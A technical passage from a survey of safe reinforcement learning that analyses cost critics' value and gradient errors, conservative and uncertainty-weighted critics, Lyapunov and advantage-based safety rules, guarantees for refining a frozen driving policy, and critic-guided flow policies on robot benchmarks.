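This is never off by more than 0.1, so it would do very well in a test of predicted costs. But its slope is 10 + 20 cos(200a), which ranges from -10 to 30. At the nominal throttle of 0.8 the slope is -9.5, so the cost step would open the throttle further.

Real networks are usually smoother than this, but temporal-difference learning does nothing to rule out such errors, because it fits the critic's values and not its gradient (*Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms*, 2024).

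In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) fixed a randomly initialised policy for a simulated pendulum, trained only its critic, and compared the critic's action gradients with the true ones, which they could calculate from the simulator. The critic trained by ordinary temporal differences completely failed to predict the gradients. They also proved that the error in a policy's training update is at most a constant times the critic's average gradient error, a bound that does not include the critic's value error.

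To fix this, they train the slope directly. They learn a differentiable model of how the state changes, use it to calculate how the temporal-difference error varies with the action, and penalise that variation. They found that this penalty alone led to degenerate solutions, so the loss also includes the ordinary temporal-difference error. In the pendulum test, the critic's gradients became steadily more accurate. The method roughly doubles training time and adds the risk that the learned model is wrong.

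Ordinary critics can still train reasonably good policies with such poor gradients. This may be because training averages over a huge number of states and updates, so some of the errors cancel. Refinement acts immediately on the gradient in a single state, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

Noise makes slopes harder to learn. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) trained simulated robots with observations multiplied by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, redrawn each episode. With this noise, D'Oro and Jaśkowski's method lost much of its performance on two of the six tasks. A version that learns a whole distribution of slopes beat every competitor on three of the tasks, but it had no clear advantage without noise. This is relevant to upper-tail costs, whose slopes come from the rarer and noisier outcomes.

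Another option, which takes less work, is to avoid differentiating the network. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* estimates the slope from the critic's values alone. The simplest version compares the predicted costs of two nearby actions. In the ripple example, comparing throttles of 0.75 and 0.85 gives a slope between 8 and 12, because the ripple can change the difference in predicted cost by at most 0.2 over a distance of 0.1. This takes two critic evaluations per control, which a graphics card can run together.

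This smooths out ripples, but it cannot make up for recorded drives that contain only one action per state. In a simulator, one can return to the same state and try several throttles. On a real car, small random changes to the policy's actions, kept within safe limits, serve the same purpose.

### How optimisation exploits errors

Even a critic whose errors average zero becomes misleading when an optimiser uses its estimates to choose actions. Suppose ten candidate actions all have a true cost of 7, the limit is 6, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each action has a 16% chance of appearing safe. The chance that at least one appears safe is 82%, and a search for a safe action will then pick an action that exceeds the limit.

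This is critic exploitation, and gradient steps can also cause it by following a false slope into a dip that exists only in the network's estimates. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in training, in which an overly aggressive policy may exploit large, spurious gradients.

The dangerous errors are overestimates by the reward critic and underestimates by the cost critic, because the adjustment steps favor actions with those errors. The opposite errors mostly reduce performance. If the cost critic overestimates the cost of a harmless throttle setting, the car slows down unnecessarily. Because it then avoids that setting, it may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

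Using the same critics for training and refinement adds to the problem. Han and Feng's policy learns to maximise the reward critic's average minus a multiple of the cost critic's average. The nominal action therefore already scores well with these critics, partly because of their errors, which remain at run time. Training a second pair of critics on separate drives after freezing the policy would make the test more independent.

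### Pessimistic estimates

A common defence is to train two or more critics from different random starting points and use the more pessimistic estimate. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, take the minimum of two reward critics and the maximum of two hazard critics. (A hazard critic predicts the worst future violation instead of the total cost.)

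In the ten-candidate example, the chance that an unsafe action passes is 82% with one cost critic and 23% with the maximum of two independent critics. Critics trained on the same data tend to share their errors, so the real benefit will be smaller. The maximum also overestimates the cost, by 0.56 on average when the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, so a limit of 6 works more like 5.4.

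In-sample learning addresses the errors that build up in the training targets. For reward, it fits a state value V_r(s) using only recorded actions, with an uneven squared loss that pulls V_r towards the values of the better ones. The critic's target is then r + γ V_r(s'), so training never uses the value of an action outside the data. Keswani and colleagues reverse the weighting for their hazard critic, which pulls its state value towards those of lower-hazard recorded actions. They do this because minimising over all possible actions would select actions whose hazard the critic underestimates.

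A hazard critic trained in this way predicts what happens if the agent keeps choosing among the safer recorded actions. A frozen policy might not do so, in which case the critic would underestimate the hazard.

In-sample learning also leaves the critic untested at the actions that refinement will try. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reward critic for training robot policies that generate actions from random noise. The policy updates depend directly on the critic's gradient at the policy's own actions. On the two hardest block-moving tasks, an in-sample critic did little better than an unmodified one. A penalty that lowers the critic's value at the policy's actions, relative to the recorded ones, worked best. Lin and colleagues use an in-sample critic successfully at run time, but this depends on the critic extrapolating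 well near the recorded actions.

For cost, the pessimistic adjustment has to go upwards. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. They add this term to the temporal-difference loss:

α × [ average Q_c at recorded actions - average Q_c at the policy's actions ]

Minimising the critic's loss raises the predicted cost of the policy's actions and lowers that of recorded ones, and α sets the strength of both effects. During training, the agent redraws its action until the predicted risk is low enough, up to 100 times. The method cut catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods for safe exploration.

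The term needs a change to suit refinement. If a deterministic frozen policy generated all the data, its actions are the same as the recorded actions, and the two averages cancel. The second average should instead cover refined actions, since those might exploit the critic.

Even then, the adjustment can weaken the correction. In the throttle example, the predicted cost falls from 10 at a throttle of 0.8 to 6 at 0.4. Raising the estimate at 0.4 by 2 halves the average slope, and raising it by more than 4 reverses the slope. This kind of pessimism about reward keeps the action close to familiar ones, which is usually desirable, but the same pessimism about cost can keep the car near an action that already breaks the limit. Adding the same margin to every cost estimate would preserve the slope but also trigger refinement in states where the nominal action is fine.

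### The Uncertain Safety Critic

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this excess caution with an Uncertain Safety Critic, which applies the conservative term mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each recorded step, the method estimates how much a small change in that sample would alter the critic's weights. A large effect means little other data supports the critic's cost estimate. The logarithm of one plus the size of this effect sets the strength of the conservative term, and that strength doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

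After each update, a second stage selects the most uncertain samples. It gives each one an artificial cost target, interpolated from similar states and actions where the critic's estimates are less uncertain. It then moves the critic towards these targets while limiting how much the critic can change. Without this stage, costs were higher on all six test tasks.

They compared three critics on CarGoal2, in which a simulated car has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 5:

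| Critic | Gradient error | Safe-unsafe contrast error | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.09 | 7.54 | 5.65 |
| Conservative | 1.95 | 0.04 | 8.65 | 5.28 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 0.10 | 0.08 | 8.84 | 5.05 |

The conservative critic separates safe from unsafe areas best, but its gradients are by far the worst, and that weakness matters most for refinement. The new critic's gradient error is 83% lower than the ordinary critic's. This error is measured by comparing maps of predicted cost with the true hazards, so it is only indirect evidence about the gradients with respect to the action.

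The safety results are more modest. The costs on CarGoal2 have standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.0, larger than the differences between the critics. The headline reduction of about 40% in safety violations matches a comparison with an unconstrained agent on another task, CarButton1, where the new critic's cost was 6.01 and that agent's was 9.50. The ordinary and conservative critics had lower costs on that task, 5.96 and 5.57, but the new critic had the highest reward. The new critic's average cost met the limit on only two of the six tasks. All of these experiments used the critic to train a policy, not to refine a frozen one.

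Anyone adapting the method should also check the sign of the conservative term against the public code. Minimising the loss as printed lowers the predicted cost of randomly drawn actions and raises that of the recorded one, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. In a refinement loop, the printed version could make untried actions look safer than they are.

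### Checking against measured costs

One can test a cost critic's predictions by running the car in the simulator from a chosen state and action, following the policy from the training target after that, and adding up the discounted costs. With γ = 0.99 and twenty decisions a second, costs more than 23 seconds away have a weight below 1%, so fairly short runs are enough. The average total over many runs should match the critic's average, and about 100 out of 1,000 totals should exceed its 0.9 quantile.

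The test should include the actions that the loop selects. A critic can be right on average over all throttles and still underestimate the cost of the selected ones, because the loop tends to select actions whose cost is underestimated. If selected actions with a predicted cost of about 5.5 have an actual average cost of 6.8, one can add 1.3 to the estimates in that range. The correction should then be tested on fresh runs, since it also changes which actions the loop selects.

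An offset corrects the level of the estimates but not their slope. We can check the slope by restarting the simulator from the same state with a slightly higher and a slightly lower throttle, then comparing the difference in measured cost with the predicted difference. Replaying the same traffic in both runs removes much of the noise. If the two differences often have opposite signs, no choice of step size will make the loop reliable.

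Han and Feng choose η using simulations that measure how much refinement lowers the average cost of a whole drive. These simulations check the outcome that matters most, but they cannot show whether a failure comes from the critic's level, its slope or the loop. Errors in how the simulator models the real car also affect both kinds of check.

### Retraining for the refined policy

Running the refined car produces data that the original critics lacked. If the loop picks an action because the critic underestimates its cost, the data include what happened next, and training the critic on them can correct the error while the policy's weights stay frozen. Han and Feng update the five numbers and η during deployment but leave the critics unchanged.

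For the cost critic to estimate costs under the refined actions, its target can be c + γ Q_c(s', a'), where a' is the action the car executed in the next state. This reduces the problem Lin and colleagues describe, because a' comes from the recorded data rather than from a new search through the critic being trained.

Retraining the critic can also undo the improvement by changing which actions the loop refines. In the earlier example, the car's cost is 20 without refinement and 10 when it drives gently. A critic trained on the gentle drives estimates the cost of the nominal action as 0.2 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.1. With a limit of 15, the nominal action now passes in every state, so the loop stops refining and the true cost returns to 20. The estimate was correct for a car that takes one nominal action and then drives gently, but the loop now accepts the nominal action at every step.

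A consistent solution exists if the car can choose an action that costs 0.15 per step. Its total is exactly 15, and the critic puts the nominal action at 0.2 + 0.99 × 15 = 15.05, just over the limit, so the loop keeps correcting it. Fully retraining the critic before each switch can jump back and forth past this solution, whereas small updates can settle on it because the loop's choices change along the way. But small updates require newly refined actions in the training targets, which brings back the risk of accumulating errors. A practical compromise is to keep the old critic on the car, train its replacement separately, and switch only after testing the complete refined system with the new critic.

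## Setting the cost limit and what can be guaranteed

Han and Feng use one number, d, both to limit the expected cost of a whole drive and as the threshold their loop compares with the predicted future cost in every state. A refiner can pass the per-state test at every step and still exceed the whole-drive limit by a factor of a hundred, even though both quantities are discounted totals.

### Passing every test and missing the limit

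Suppose the fixed policy never incurs any cost, and a refiner may replace its action with any action whose predicted cost Q_c is at most d = 10. In every state, one tempting action brings a high reward, costs 10 immediately and has no later effect. The cost critic assumes that the fixed policy takes over at the next step, so it predicts 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 10, and the action passes. The same thing happens at every later step. The discounted total is

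10 + 9.9 + 9.801 + ... = d / (1 - γ) = 1,000

The critic made no error, but the refiner departs from the fixed policy at every step.

Zhang and colleagues' per-state limit, δ, avoids this problem because their Q_c describes the corrected policy. If this Q_c is at most δ in the first state, the expected total cost is also at most δ.

They also show how δ limits the expected cost at individual steps. Let ε be the largest acceptable expected cost at any one step. If δ ≤ ε γ^T, the expected cost stays at or below ε at every step within the next T steps. If it exceeded ε at some step T' ≤ T, that step alone would add more than ε γ^T' to the total, and the total would exceed δ because ε γ^T' ≥ ε γ^T ≥ δ.

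This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and the experiments' δ of 0.1, ε is 0.27. Since an unsafe step has a cost of 1 in these tasks, the guarantee allows up to a 27% chance of being unsafe 100 steps ahead. Limiting that chance to 1% would require a δ of 0.0037.

If the critic describes only the fixed policy, a crude fix is to set the per-state limit to (1 - γ)d, which is 0.1 in the example. Costs are never negative, so Q_c is at least as large as the immediate cost. Keeping Q_c at or below 0.1 therefore keeps each step's cost at or below 0.1 and the total at or below 10. But a fixed policy with an expected total of 8 would fail this test almost everywhere, even though it meets the overall limit. A more useful rule has to compare an action's cost with the cost the fixed policy would have incurred anyway.

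### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma gives the exact gap in total cost between two policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The derivation below follows the proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025).

Let π be the fixed policy and π' the refined one. V_c, Q_c and the cost advantage A_c all belong to π. When the refined car takes action a_t in state s_t, the cost advantage is

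A_c(s_t, a_t) = E[ c_t + γ V_c(s_{t+1}) ] - V_c(s_t)

Now weight each step's advantage by γ^t and add them up along one of the refined car's drives. Leaving out the averages for a moment, the first three steps contribute

```
   c_0  + γ  V_c(s_1) −    V_c(s_0)
+ γ c_1  + γ² V_c(s_2) − γ  V_c(s_1)
+ γ² c_2 + γ³ V_c(s_3) − γ² V_c(s_2)
```

The V_c term in the middle of each line cancels the last term of the next line. As the drive goes on, the one left over at the end shrinks to zero. What remains is the refined car's discounted cost minus V_c(s_0), the fixed policy's expected cost from the same start. Averaging over drives gives the lemma:

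J_c(π') - J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A_c(s_t, a_t) ]

In the counterexample the advantage is 10 at every step, so the lemma gives 1,000 straight away.

The average runs over the states that the refined car visits, while the advantages come from the fixed policy's critic. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* states the lemma the other way round, with the original policy's states and the new policy's values. Neither version works with the original policy's drives and the original critic alone. (Constrained policy optimisation makes do with those two, at the price of an error term that grows as the policies move apart.)

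### Rules for each action

If the refined action never has a higher Q_c than the nominal action a0, every advantage is zero or negative, and the total cost cannot rise. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use this argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* to decide when a backup policy should override a learning agent. They note that the backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state. In a state that is already dangerous, an absolute limit may reject every action, but a rule based on the advantage still accepts the backup policy's action.

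A fixed policy that is comfortably within the limit leaves some room for extra cost. If the advantage is at most ε in every state, the total rises by at most

ε (1 + γ + γ² + ...) = ε / (1 - γ)

With a current cost of 8, a limit of 10 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is ε = 0.01 × (10 - 8) = 0.02 per step. In the earlier throttle example, where the predicted cost rises by 10 per unit of throttle, the refiner can open the throttle by only 0.002.

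The bound assumes that the refiner uses the full allowance at every step. Steps where it keeps a0 have an advantage of zero and add nothing. If the refiner changes the action on at most 5% of steps, weighted by the discount, the allowance for each changed action can be 0.4. The share of steps it changes depends on where the refined car goes, so it has to be measured on that car.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, build the same allowance, (1 - γ) times the unused part of the limit, into a correction formula. Let b be the action of a policy known to meet the limit, u the action proposed in its place, and g the slope of the predicted cost at b. The nearest acceptable action, treating the cost as a straight line, is

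a = u - λ g  with  λ = max(0, [ g · (u - b) - ε ] / ‖g‖²)

For b = 0.8, u = 0.9, g = 10 and ε = 0.02, this gives λ = 0.0098 and a throttle of 0.802. The paper's formula has a plus sign before λg, which would push the action further over the limit, so anyone copying it should change it to a minus.

### What Han and Feng's test achieves in the ideal case

The lemma also shows that whether Han and Feng can use d in every state depends on how they choose the action. The counterexample applies to their optimisation problem, which accepts any action with a predicted cost up to d, but not to their loop, which leaves a0 unchanged whenever a0 passes.

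Suppose the critic is exact, the test uses the average cost, every correction brings Q_c to d or below, and the car executes each correction in full. An unchanged action then has an advantage of zero, and a corrected action has a negative advantage because its Q_c is at most d, while that of a0 was above d. The first action of the drive, corrected or not, has a Q_c of at most d, and later corrections can only lower the expected cost. The expected total is therefore at most d, even if the fixed policy's own expected total is above d.

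The real loop does not always end at or below d, because it also tests the upper-tail cost, and an action can lower that cost while raising the average. Suppose a0 has an average cost of 3 and an upper-tail cost of 12, and the refined action has 8 and 9.5. With d = 10, the loop ranks the refined action above a0, although its advantage is +5. Comparing the two averages before accepting a correction would catch this, and the critic's quantiles already provide them.

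Blending does less damage because the expected total cost cannot rise as long as the blend's predicted cost lies between those of the two actions. The total may still stay above d.

### How much a critic error can cost

All of these rules assume exact values. Suppose instead that the critic can be wrong by up to 0.05 for any action. If its estimate is 0.05 too low for the refined action and 0.05 too high for a0, a refined action with a true advantage of 0.1 appears to have none and passes even the strictest rule. If this happens at every step, the total rises by 0.1 / 0.01 = 10.

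Wagener and colleagues prove a bound of the same size. They require the critic's estimate plus a slack σ to be at least the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The total cost is then at most the critic's estimate at the start plus (σ + ε) / (1 - γ), where ε is the allowed advantage. With γ = 0.99, a critic within 0.05 of one that meets the condition with σ = 0 has a slack of 1.99 × 0.05, which adds 9.95 to the bound.

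In their setting, the total cost is a probability of failure, which cannot exceed 1, so a bound near 10 is uninformative. To guarantee an increase below 0.1, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.0005. The bound is not much more useful for the car with a cost of 8 and a limit of 10, because an error of 0.01, about 0.13% of the predicted cost, could use up its entire margin.

The worst case occurs only if the critics err in the harmful direction at every step. Random errors would partly cancel, but optimizing actions against the critics tends to select harmful errors. The bound is probably far too pessimistic for most cars, though only driving them would show by how much.

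Drives of the refined car can replace the worst case with a measurement. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves that the cancelling sum works for any value function, however inaccurate. Writing V̂_c for the critic's estimate,

J_c(π') = V̂_c(s_0) + E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c_t + γ V̂_c(s_{t+1}) - V̂_c(s_t) ) ]

The inner bracket uses only recorded costs and the critic's outputs. If it averages 0.03 per step, the refined car's total cost is about 3 higher than the critic predicts at the start. The bracket also shows in which states the excess arises. If only the total is needed, adding up the recorded costs is easier.

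*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises the lemma to an arbitrary action-value function. The excess at each step then splits into the critic's predicted advantage and its one-step error, so an engineer can tell whether the excess came from the refiner choosing an action with a higher predicted cost or from an error in the critic.

### The Lyapunov condition

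A uniform allowance fails when the fixed policy's cost is over the limit, which is the usual reason for refining the policy. If its cost is 12 and the limit is 10, the formula gives an allowance of -0.02, so every action's cost would have to be at least 0.02 lower than a0's. No action can meet this requirement on an empty road, where a0's cost is already zero, so the allowance has to vary from state to state.

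Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to do this. They borrow the Lyapunov function from control theory, where it tracks a quantity such as energy that a stable system keeps losing. Here the function L(s) acts as a cost budget for each state. With discounting, it has to satisfy

L(s_0) ≤ d  and  c(s, a) + γ E[ L(s') ] ≤ L(s) in every state s, for the action a that the policy takes there

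In words, the cost of the current step plus the discounted budget for the next state must fit within the present budget. Adding up these inequalities along a drive makes the L terms cancel as before, which leaves a total cost of at most L(s_0), and so at most d. The rules so far are all special cases:

| Budget L(s) | Rule for each action | Requirement at the start |
|---|---|---|
| d in every state | c(s, a) ≤ (1 - γ)d | none |
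| V_c(s) | Q_c(s, a) ≤ V_c(s) | V_c(s_0) ≤ d |
| V_c(s) + ε / (1 - γ) | A_c(s, a) ≤ ε | V_c(s_0) + ε / (1 - γ) ≤ d |

The first row shows what went wrong in the counterexample. A budget of 10 in every state allows a cost of 0.1 per step, because the car must still have a budget of 10 left at the next step.

The budget can also be based on a policy other than the fixed one. Suppose a cautious fallback policy has an expected total cost of 5 and its own cost critic. With a limit of 10, a refiner can accept any action whose estimated cost under the fallback's critic is at most 0.05 higher than that of the fallback's own action. The fallback's action is therefore always acceptable, and a fixed policy with a cost of 12 can still be used in a system that stays under 10. The drawback is that the refiner interferes often, because an ordinary driving action may well exceed a very cautious one by more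 than 0.05.

Allowances can also differ between states, so that a car has more freedom when merging than on an open road. Chow and colleagues look for the set of allowances with the largest sum, which puts the entire spare budget in the state that the baseline policy visits least. With a spare budget of 2 and a state that comes up once in ten drives, the allowance there is 20. A safety engineer probably wouldn't choose this. Their simpler option is to divide the spare budget by the expected number of steps in an episode. If allowances vary, the critic has to be trained on the cost plus the allowance, because the budget for the next state has to include the allowances still to come.

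As with the simpler rules, the guarantee does not account for errors in the learned functions. In a simulated robot navigation task, Chow and colleagues found in 2019 that every algorithm they compared, including their own, settled at a cost above the limit. They attribute this to approximation errors and the randomness of the task.

### Spending what remains of the budget

Another approach keeps a running account. If the car has already incurred some cost, the limit for the next action should shrink accordingly. The discounted cost so far plus γ^t times the predicted future cost must not exceed d, which gives the rule

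Q_c(s_t, a_t) ≤ b_t  with  b_0 = d  and  b_{t+1} = (b_t - c_t) / γ

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget for the next step, because the critic discounts costs from the current step. In the counterexample, the first action uses the whole budget of 10. Only zero-cost actions pass after that, so the total is exactly 10.

When outcomes are random, however, the rule can let the average cost exceed the limit. Suppose, ignoring the discount, that the car has a budget of 10 and an action leads with equal chance to a state with an unavoidable cost of 20 or to a state with no further cost. The action's predicted cost is 10, so the rule allows it. After the lucky outcome, the car still has its budget of 10, and the refiner may use all of it to gain reward. After the unlucky one, the car incurs a cost of 20, so the average is 15. The low cost of lucky drives should have offset the high cost of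 unlucky ones, but the running account lets the refiner use up the difference. A rule based on the advantage would not have allowed the extra 10.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply an undiscounted remaining budget to a frozen policy. They define the margin as the budget minus the predicted future cost, and prove that it shrinks at each step by at most the sum of two errors. The first is the amount by which the critic underestimates the immediate cost plus the predicted cost after it. The second comes from predicting the next state wrongly. If the starting budget covers the predicted cost, the overspending over a whole episode is at most the sum of these errors plus the critic's estimate of how much more the chosen actions cost than the cheapest candidates. The error terms include bad luck of the kind in the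 example.

These terms can be large. In one of Kwon and colleagues' navigation tasks, the measured prediction error times the critic's measured sensitivity to it is about 0.58 per step. This term alone would exceed the task's largest budget, 15, after 27 steps. The result shows which errors matter, but it gives no useful upper limit on the cost. Kwon and colleagues say that their analysis does not certify the safety of the running system.

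### Han and Feng's theorems

To get a guarantee, Han and Feng start from a policy that meets the limit in simulation and bound how much worse it can do in the real car, instead of following the cost from step to step. Their policy also receives the encoder's five numbers describing how the car responds. Let z* be the correct numbers, ẑ the estimate from N recorded steps, and e(N) the expected distance between the two.

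The first theorem concerns the policy without refinement:

J_c(π | ẑ) ≤ d + L_c e(N)

L_c is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the expected cost can change per unit of change in z. The proof assumes that the policy meets the limit when it has the correct z, then adds the largest increase in expected cost that an error in estimating z could cause. With L_c = 5 and e(N) = 0.8, a car with a cost limit of 20 could have an expected cost of up to 20 + 5 × 0.8 = 24.

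Their notation leaves it unclear whether J_c(π | z) means the cost in a car described by z or the real car's cost when the policy receives z as input. The theorem applies to the real car only under the second reading. But they justify the smoothness assumption by saying that cost changes smoothly as the environment changes, which fits the first reading. Under the second, the assumption has to cover how the policy reacts to a wrong estimate, which their justification doesn't address.

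The theorem also requires the real car to be within the range of simulated cars used in training, and the policy to meet the limit for every car in that range. Penalty-based training usually controls an average, so a few cars with weak brakes could exceed the limit unnoticed. The paper's own driving experiment does not meet the range condition. The training cars had at least half the default braking force and the test cars had at most half, so practically every test car had weaker brakes than any training car. The experiment can still show how well the method works, but the theorem does not apply to it.

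The second theorem brings in refinement. Let Δ_c(η) be the amount by which refinement at level η lowers the expected cost of a drive. If

Δ_c(η) ≥ L_c e(N)

then the reduction makes up for the wrong estimate, and the refined car meets the limit. In the example, refinement would have to lower the cost by at least 4. This follows directly from the first theorem, and it would hold for any change to the policy that lowered the cost by that amount. Nothing in the proof depends on gradient steps, step sizes or the accuracy of the critics.

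Any guarantee therefore depends on Δ_c. Han and Feng state that it is never negative, because refinement aims at a more pessimistic cost estimate and selects more conservative actions. They prove that the estimated upper-tail cost rises with η, but this does not establish what happens on the road. By the performance difference lemma, Δ_c is non-negative only if the discounted advantages along the refined car's drives average zero or less. This condition can fail even with a perfect critic, as the action with a better tail and a worse average shows.

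Under the third theorem, a suitable η exists once N is large enough. The proof fixes an arbitrary η and takes N large enough that e(N) falls below Δ_c(η) / L_c. This requires Δ_c(η) to be strictly positive, but the preceding argument is meant to show only that it is not negative. The difference matters in practice because Δ_c approaches zero near η = 0.25 in the paper's navigation task. The proof also treats Δ_c as constant even though the estimate ẑ changes with N.

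Even with these gaps closed, the theorem would guarantee a safe η only after some unknown number of recorded steps. By then the estimate is good and, by the first theorem, the unrefined policy is already close to meeting the limit. There is no guarantee for the first few drives, when the car most needs refinement.

### Calibrating in simulation

The theorems contain three unknown quantities, which Han and Feng estimate on many simulated cars before deployment:

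1. For e(N), they compute the five numbers once from a very large set of recorded steps, as a stand-in for z*, and once from only N steps. The distance between the results is that car's error.
2. For L_c, they divide the resulting difference in the car's expected cost by this distance.
3. For Δ_c(η), they run the car with and without refinement and subtract the costs.

Each quantity varies from car to car, so the cautious choice is a high value from the range for the first two and a low value for the third. The next step is to look up an η at which the third quantity, the reduction, is at least as large as the product of the first two. Step 3 measures Δ_c directly, which is better than asserting that it is non-negative.

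In practice, however, they use the median for all three. Half of the simulated cars then have a larger estimation error than the calibration assumes, half are more sensitive to it, and half benefit less from refinement. If the three were independent, all the assumed values would hold for only one car in eight. A car can still meet the limit when one value doesn't hold, because another may be stricter than that car needs, but the calibration can no longer be used to predict how often cars will meet the limit. Stricter values would also guarantee less than Han and Feng suggest, because they take the overall confidence to be the smallest of the three separate ones. If each is 95%, the chance that all three values hold could be as low as 85%.

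A more direct calibration would skip the three quantities. One can run each simulated car with the complete refined policy and only N recorded steps, measure its average cost over many drives, and choose an η at which enough of the cars meet the limit. Testing that η on fresh cars then gives a statistical guarantee. If 59 randomly drawn cars all meet the limit, one can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such cars do, because if the share were lower, all 59 would meet it less than 5% of the time. This method needs no Lipschitz constant or assumption about the critics, but it requires accurate cost measurements. The guarantee covers only cars from the range that the simulator draws on, so a car with weaker brakes than any of them is not covered.

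## Diffusion, flow and discrete-action policies

The refinement loop adjusts an action after the policy has produced it. Many recent robot policies generate actions gradually from random noise, so a critic's gradient can also adjust an action while the policy is generating it. Other policies choose from a short list of actions, which provides no gradient, so the method has to reweight or rank the options instead.

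### From noise to an action

Suppose that in some state half of the recorded drivers used a throttle of 0.6 and the other half used 1.0. A network that minimises its squared error would output 0.8, which no driver used. A flow policy can reproduce both choices. Its training mixes each recorded action with random noise,

x = (1 - p) × noise + p × action

where the progress p runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). A network v(s, x, p), called the velocity, learns to predict the action minus the noise. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and repeats the step

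x ← x + h v(s, x, p)

With h = 0.1, this takes ten steps. Low starting values end near 0.6 and high ones near 1.0. Diffusion policies work similarly, but their network predicts the noise to remove at each step.

### Guiding the generation

Adding the reward critic's gradient at x to the velocity in every step gives misleading guidance, as Zhou, Peng and colleagues explain in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. The critic learned only from finished actions, while x is mostly noise at first and can lie far outside the action set.

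Their method, Q-Guided Flow, first predicts where the generation is heading by covering the remaining distance in one large step. It then takes the critic's gradient at that predicted action x̂:

x̂ = x + (1 - p) v(s, x, p)
x ← x + h [ v(s, x, p) + k ∇_a Q_r(s, x̂) ]

The number k sets the strength of the guidance. Each step needs one evaluation of the velocity and one critic gradient.

The throttle example shows that the choice of point matters even when the critic is perfect. Suppose 0.6 is the better throttle and the critic is exactly Q_r = -(a - 0.6)². With the ideal velocity for this data, ten steps and k = 1, two starting values lead to these throttles:

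| Starting noise | No guidance | Gradient at x | Gradient at x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

Without guidance, the first starting value already leads to the better throttle. Guidance with the gradient at x leads it to the wrong one, 1.0. Because x starts far below 0.6, the gradient pushes it up into the range of values that lead to 1.0. By the time x passes 0.6 and the gradient reverses, the velocity is already carrying it there. The predicted action x̂ is about 0.8 early on, so the gradient at x̂ correctly pushes down from both starting points.

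The chain rule requires multiplying the gradient by the rate at which x̂ changes with x, but Zhou and colleagues get better results by leaving this factor out. In the example, the factor is about 0.005 at p = 0.1 and can reach 3.6 at p = 0.9. Guidance that included it would therefore be almost absent at the start, when a small adjustment can still change the outcome, and erratic near the end.

Backpropagating through all the remaining steps gives an even more exact gradient, but a less stable one. In the example, the finished throttle is close to 0.6 for most values of x on one side of a boundary and close to 1.0 on the other, so its slope is nearly zero in most places and very steep at the boundary. On 20 robot tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that a little noise in x changed the direction of this gradient more than it changed the direction of Q-Guided Flow's. In a one-dimensional test,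 strong guidance with this gradient became unstable. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the calculation must run back through every step.

### Results on OGBench

The main experiments use 20 simulated robot tasks from OGBench, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves cubes, solves button puzzles and handles several objects in a scene. The policies learned by imitating up to 100 million recorded steps of mixed quality and output five actions at a time. All methods used the same reward critic. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten training runs and five tasks per column:

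| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | Puzzle | Scene | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Guided Flow | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |
| The same with the chain-rule factor | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| Gradient at the half-formed action | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Backpropagation through all steps | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |
| Gradient steps on the finished action | 18.5 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 20.9 | 11.8 |
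| Best policy trained on the critic | 74.3 | 13.8 | 38.2 | 78.1 | 51.1 |

The best trained policy, EDP, also predicts the finished action in one step, but uses the critic to update its weights. It did better than Q-Guided Flow on the cube tasks and worse on the others, so the overall difference of 1.8 points does not show that either method is clearly better. Q-Guided Flow's practical advantage is that users can change the guidance strength without retraining the policy. No method ever completed either of the two hardest four-cube tasks.

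Gradient steps on finished actions did very badly. The policies here imitate data of mixed quality, so their actions often need a large change, but tuning selected the smallest available step size, 0.01, in all four groups of tasks, with only three to five steps. In the throttle example, three such steps would move 0.99 to 0.97. A larger move would pass through throttles that no driver used, where a learned critic is unreliable. Guidance during generation can switch from one recorded choice to the other without passing through finished actions in between. Han and Feng's refinement loop starts from a policy that has already learned to trade reward against cost, so it may need only a small correction, and these results are weaker evidence against it.

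Best-of-N selection, the alternative that needs no gradient, generates N actions and executes the one with the highest critic score. With four candidates, it took more computation than Q-Guided Flow and performed worse, but with 16 it performed slightly better. Generating four candidates with Q-Guided Flow and picking the best matched ordinary selection from 16.

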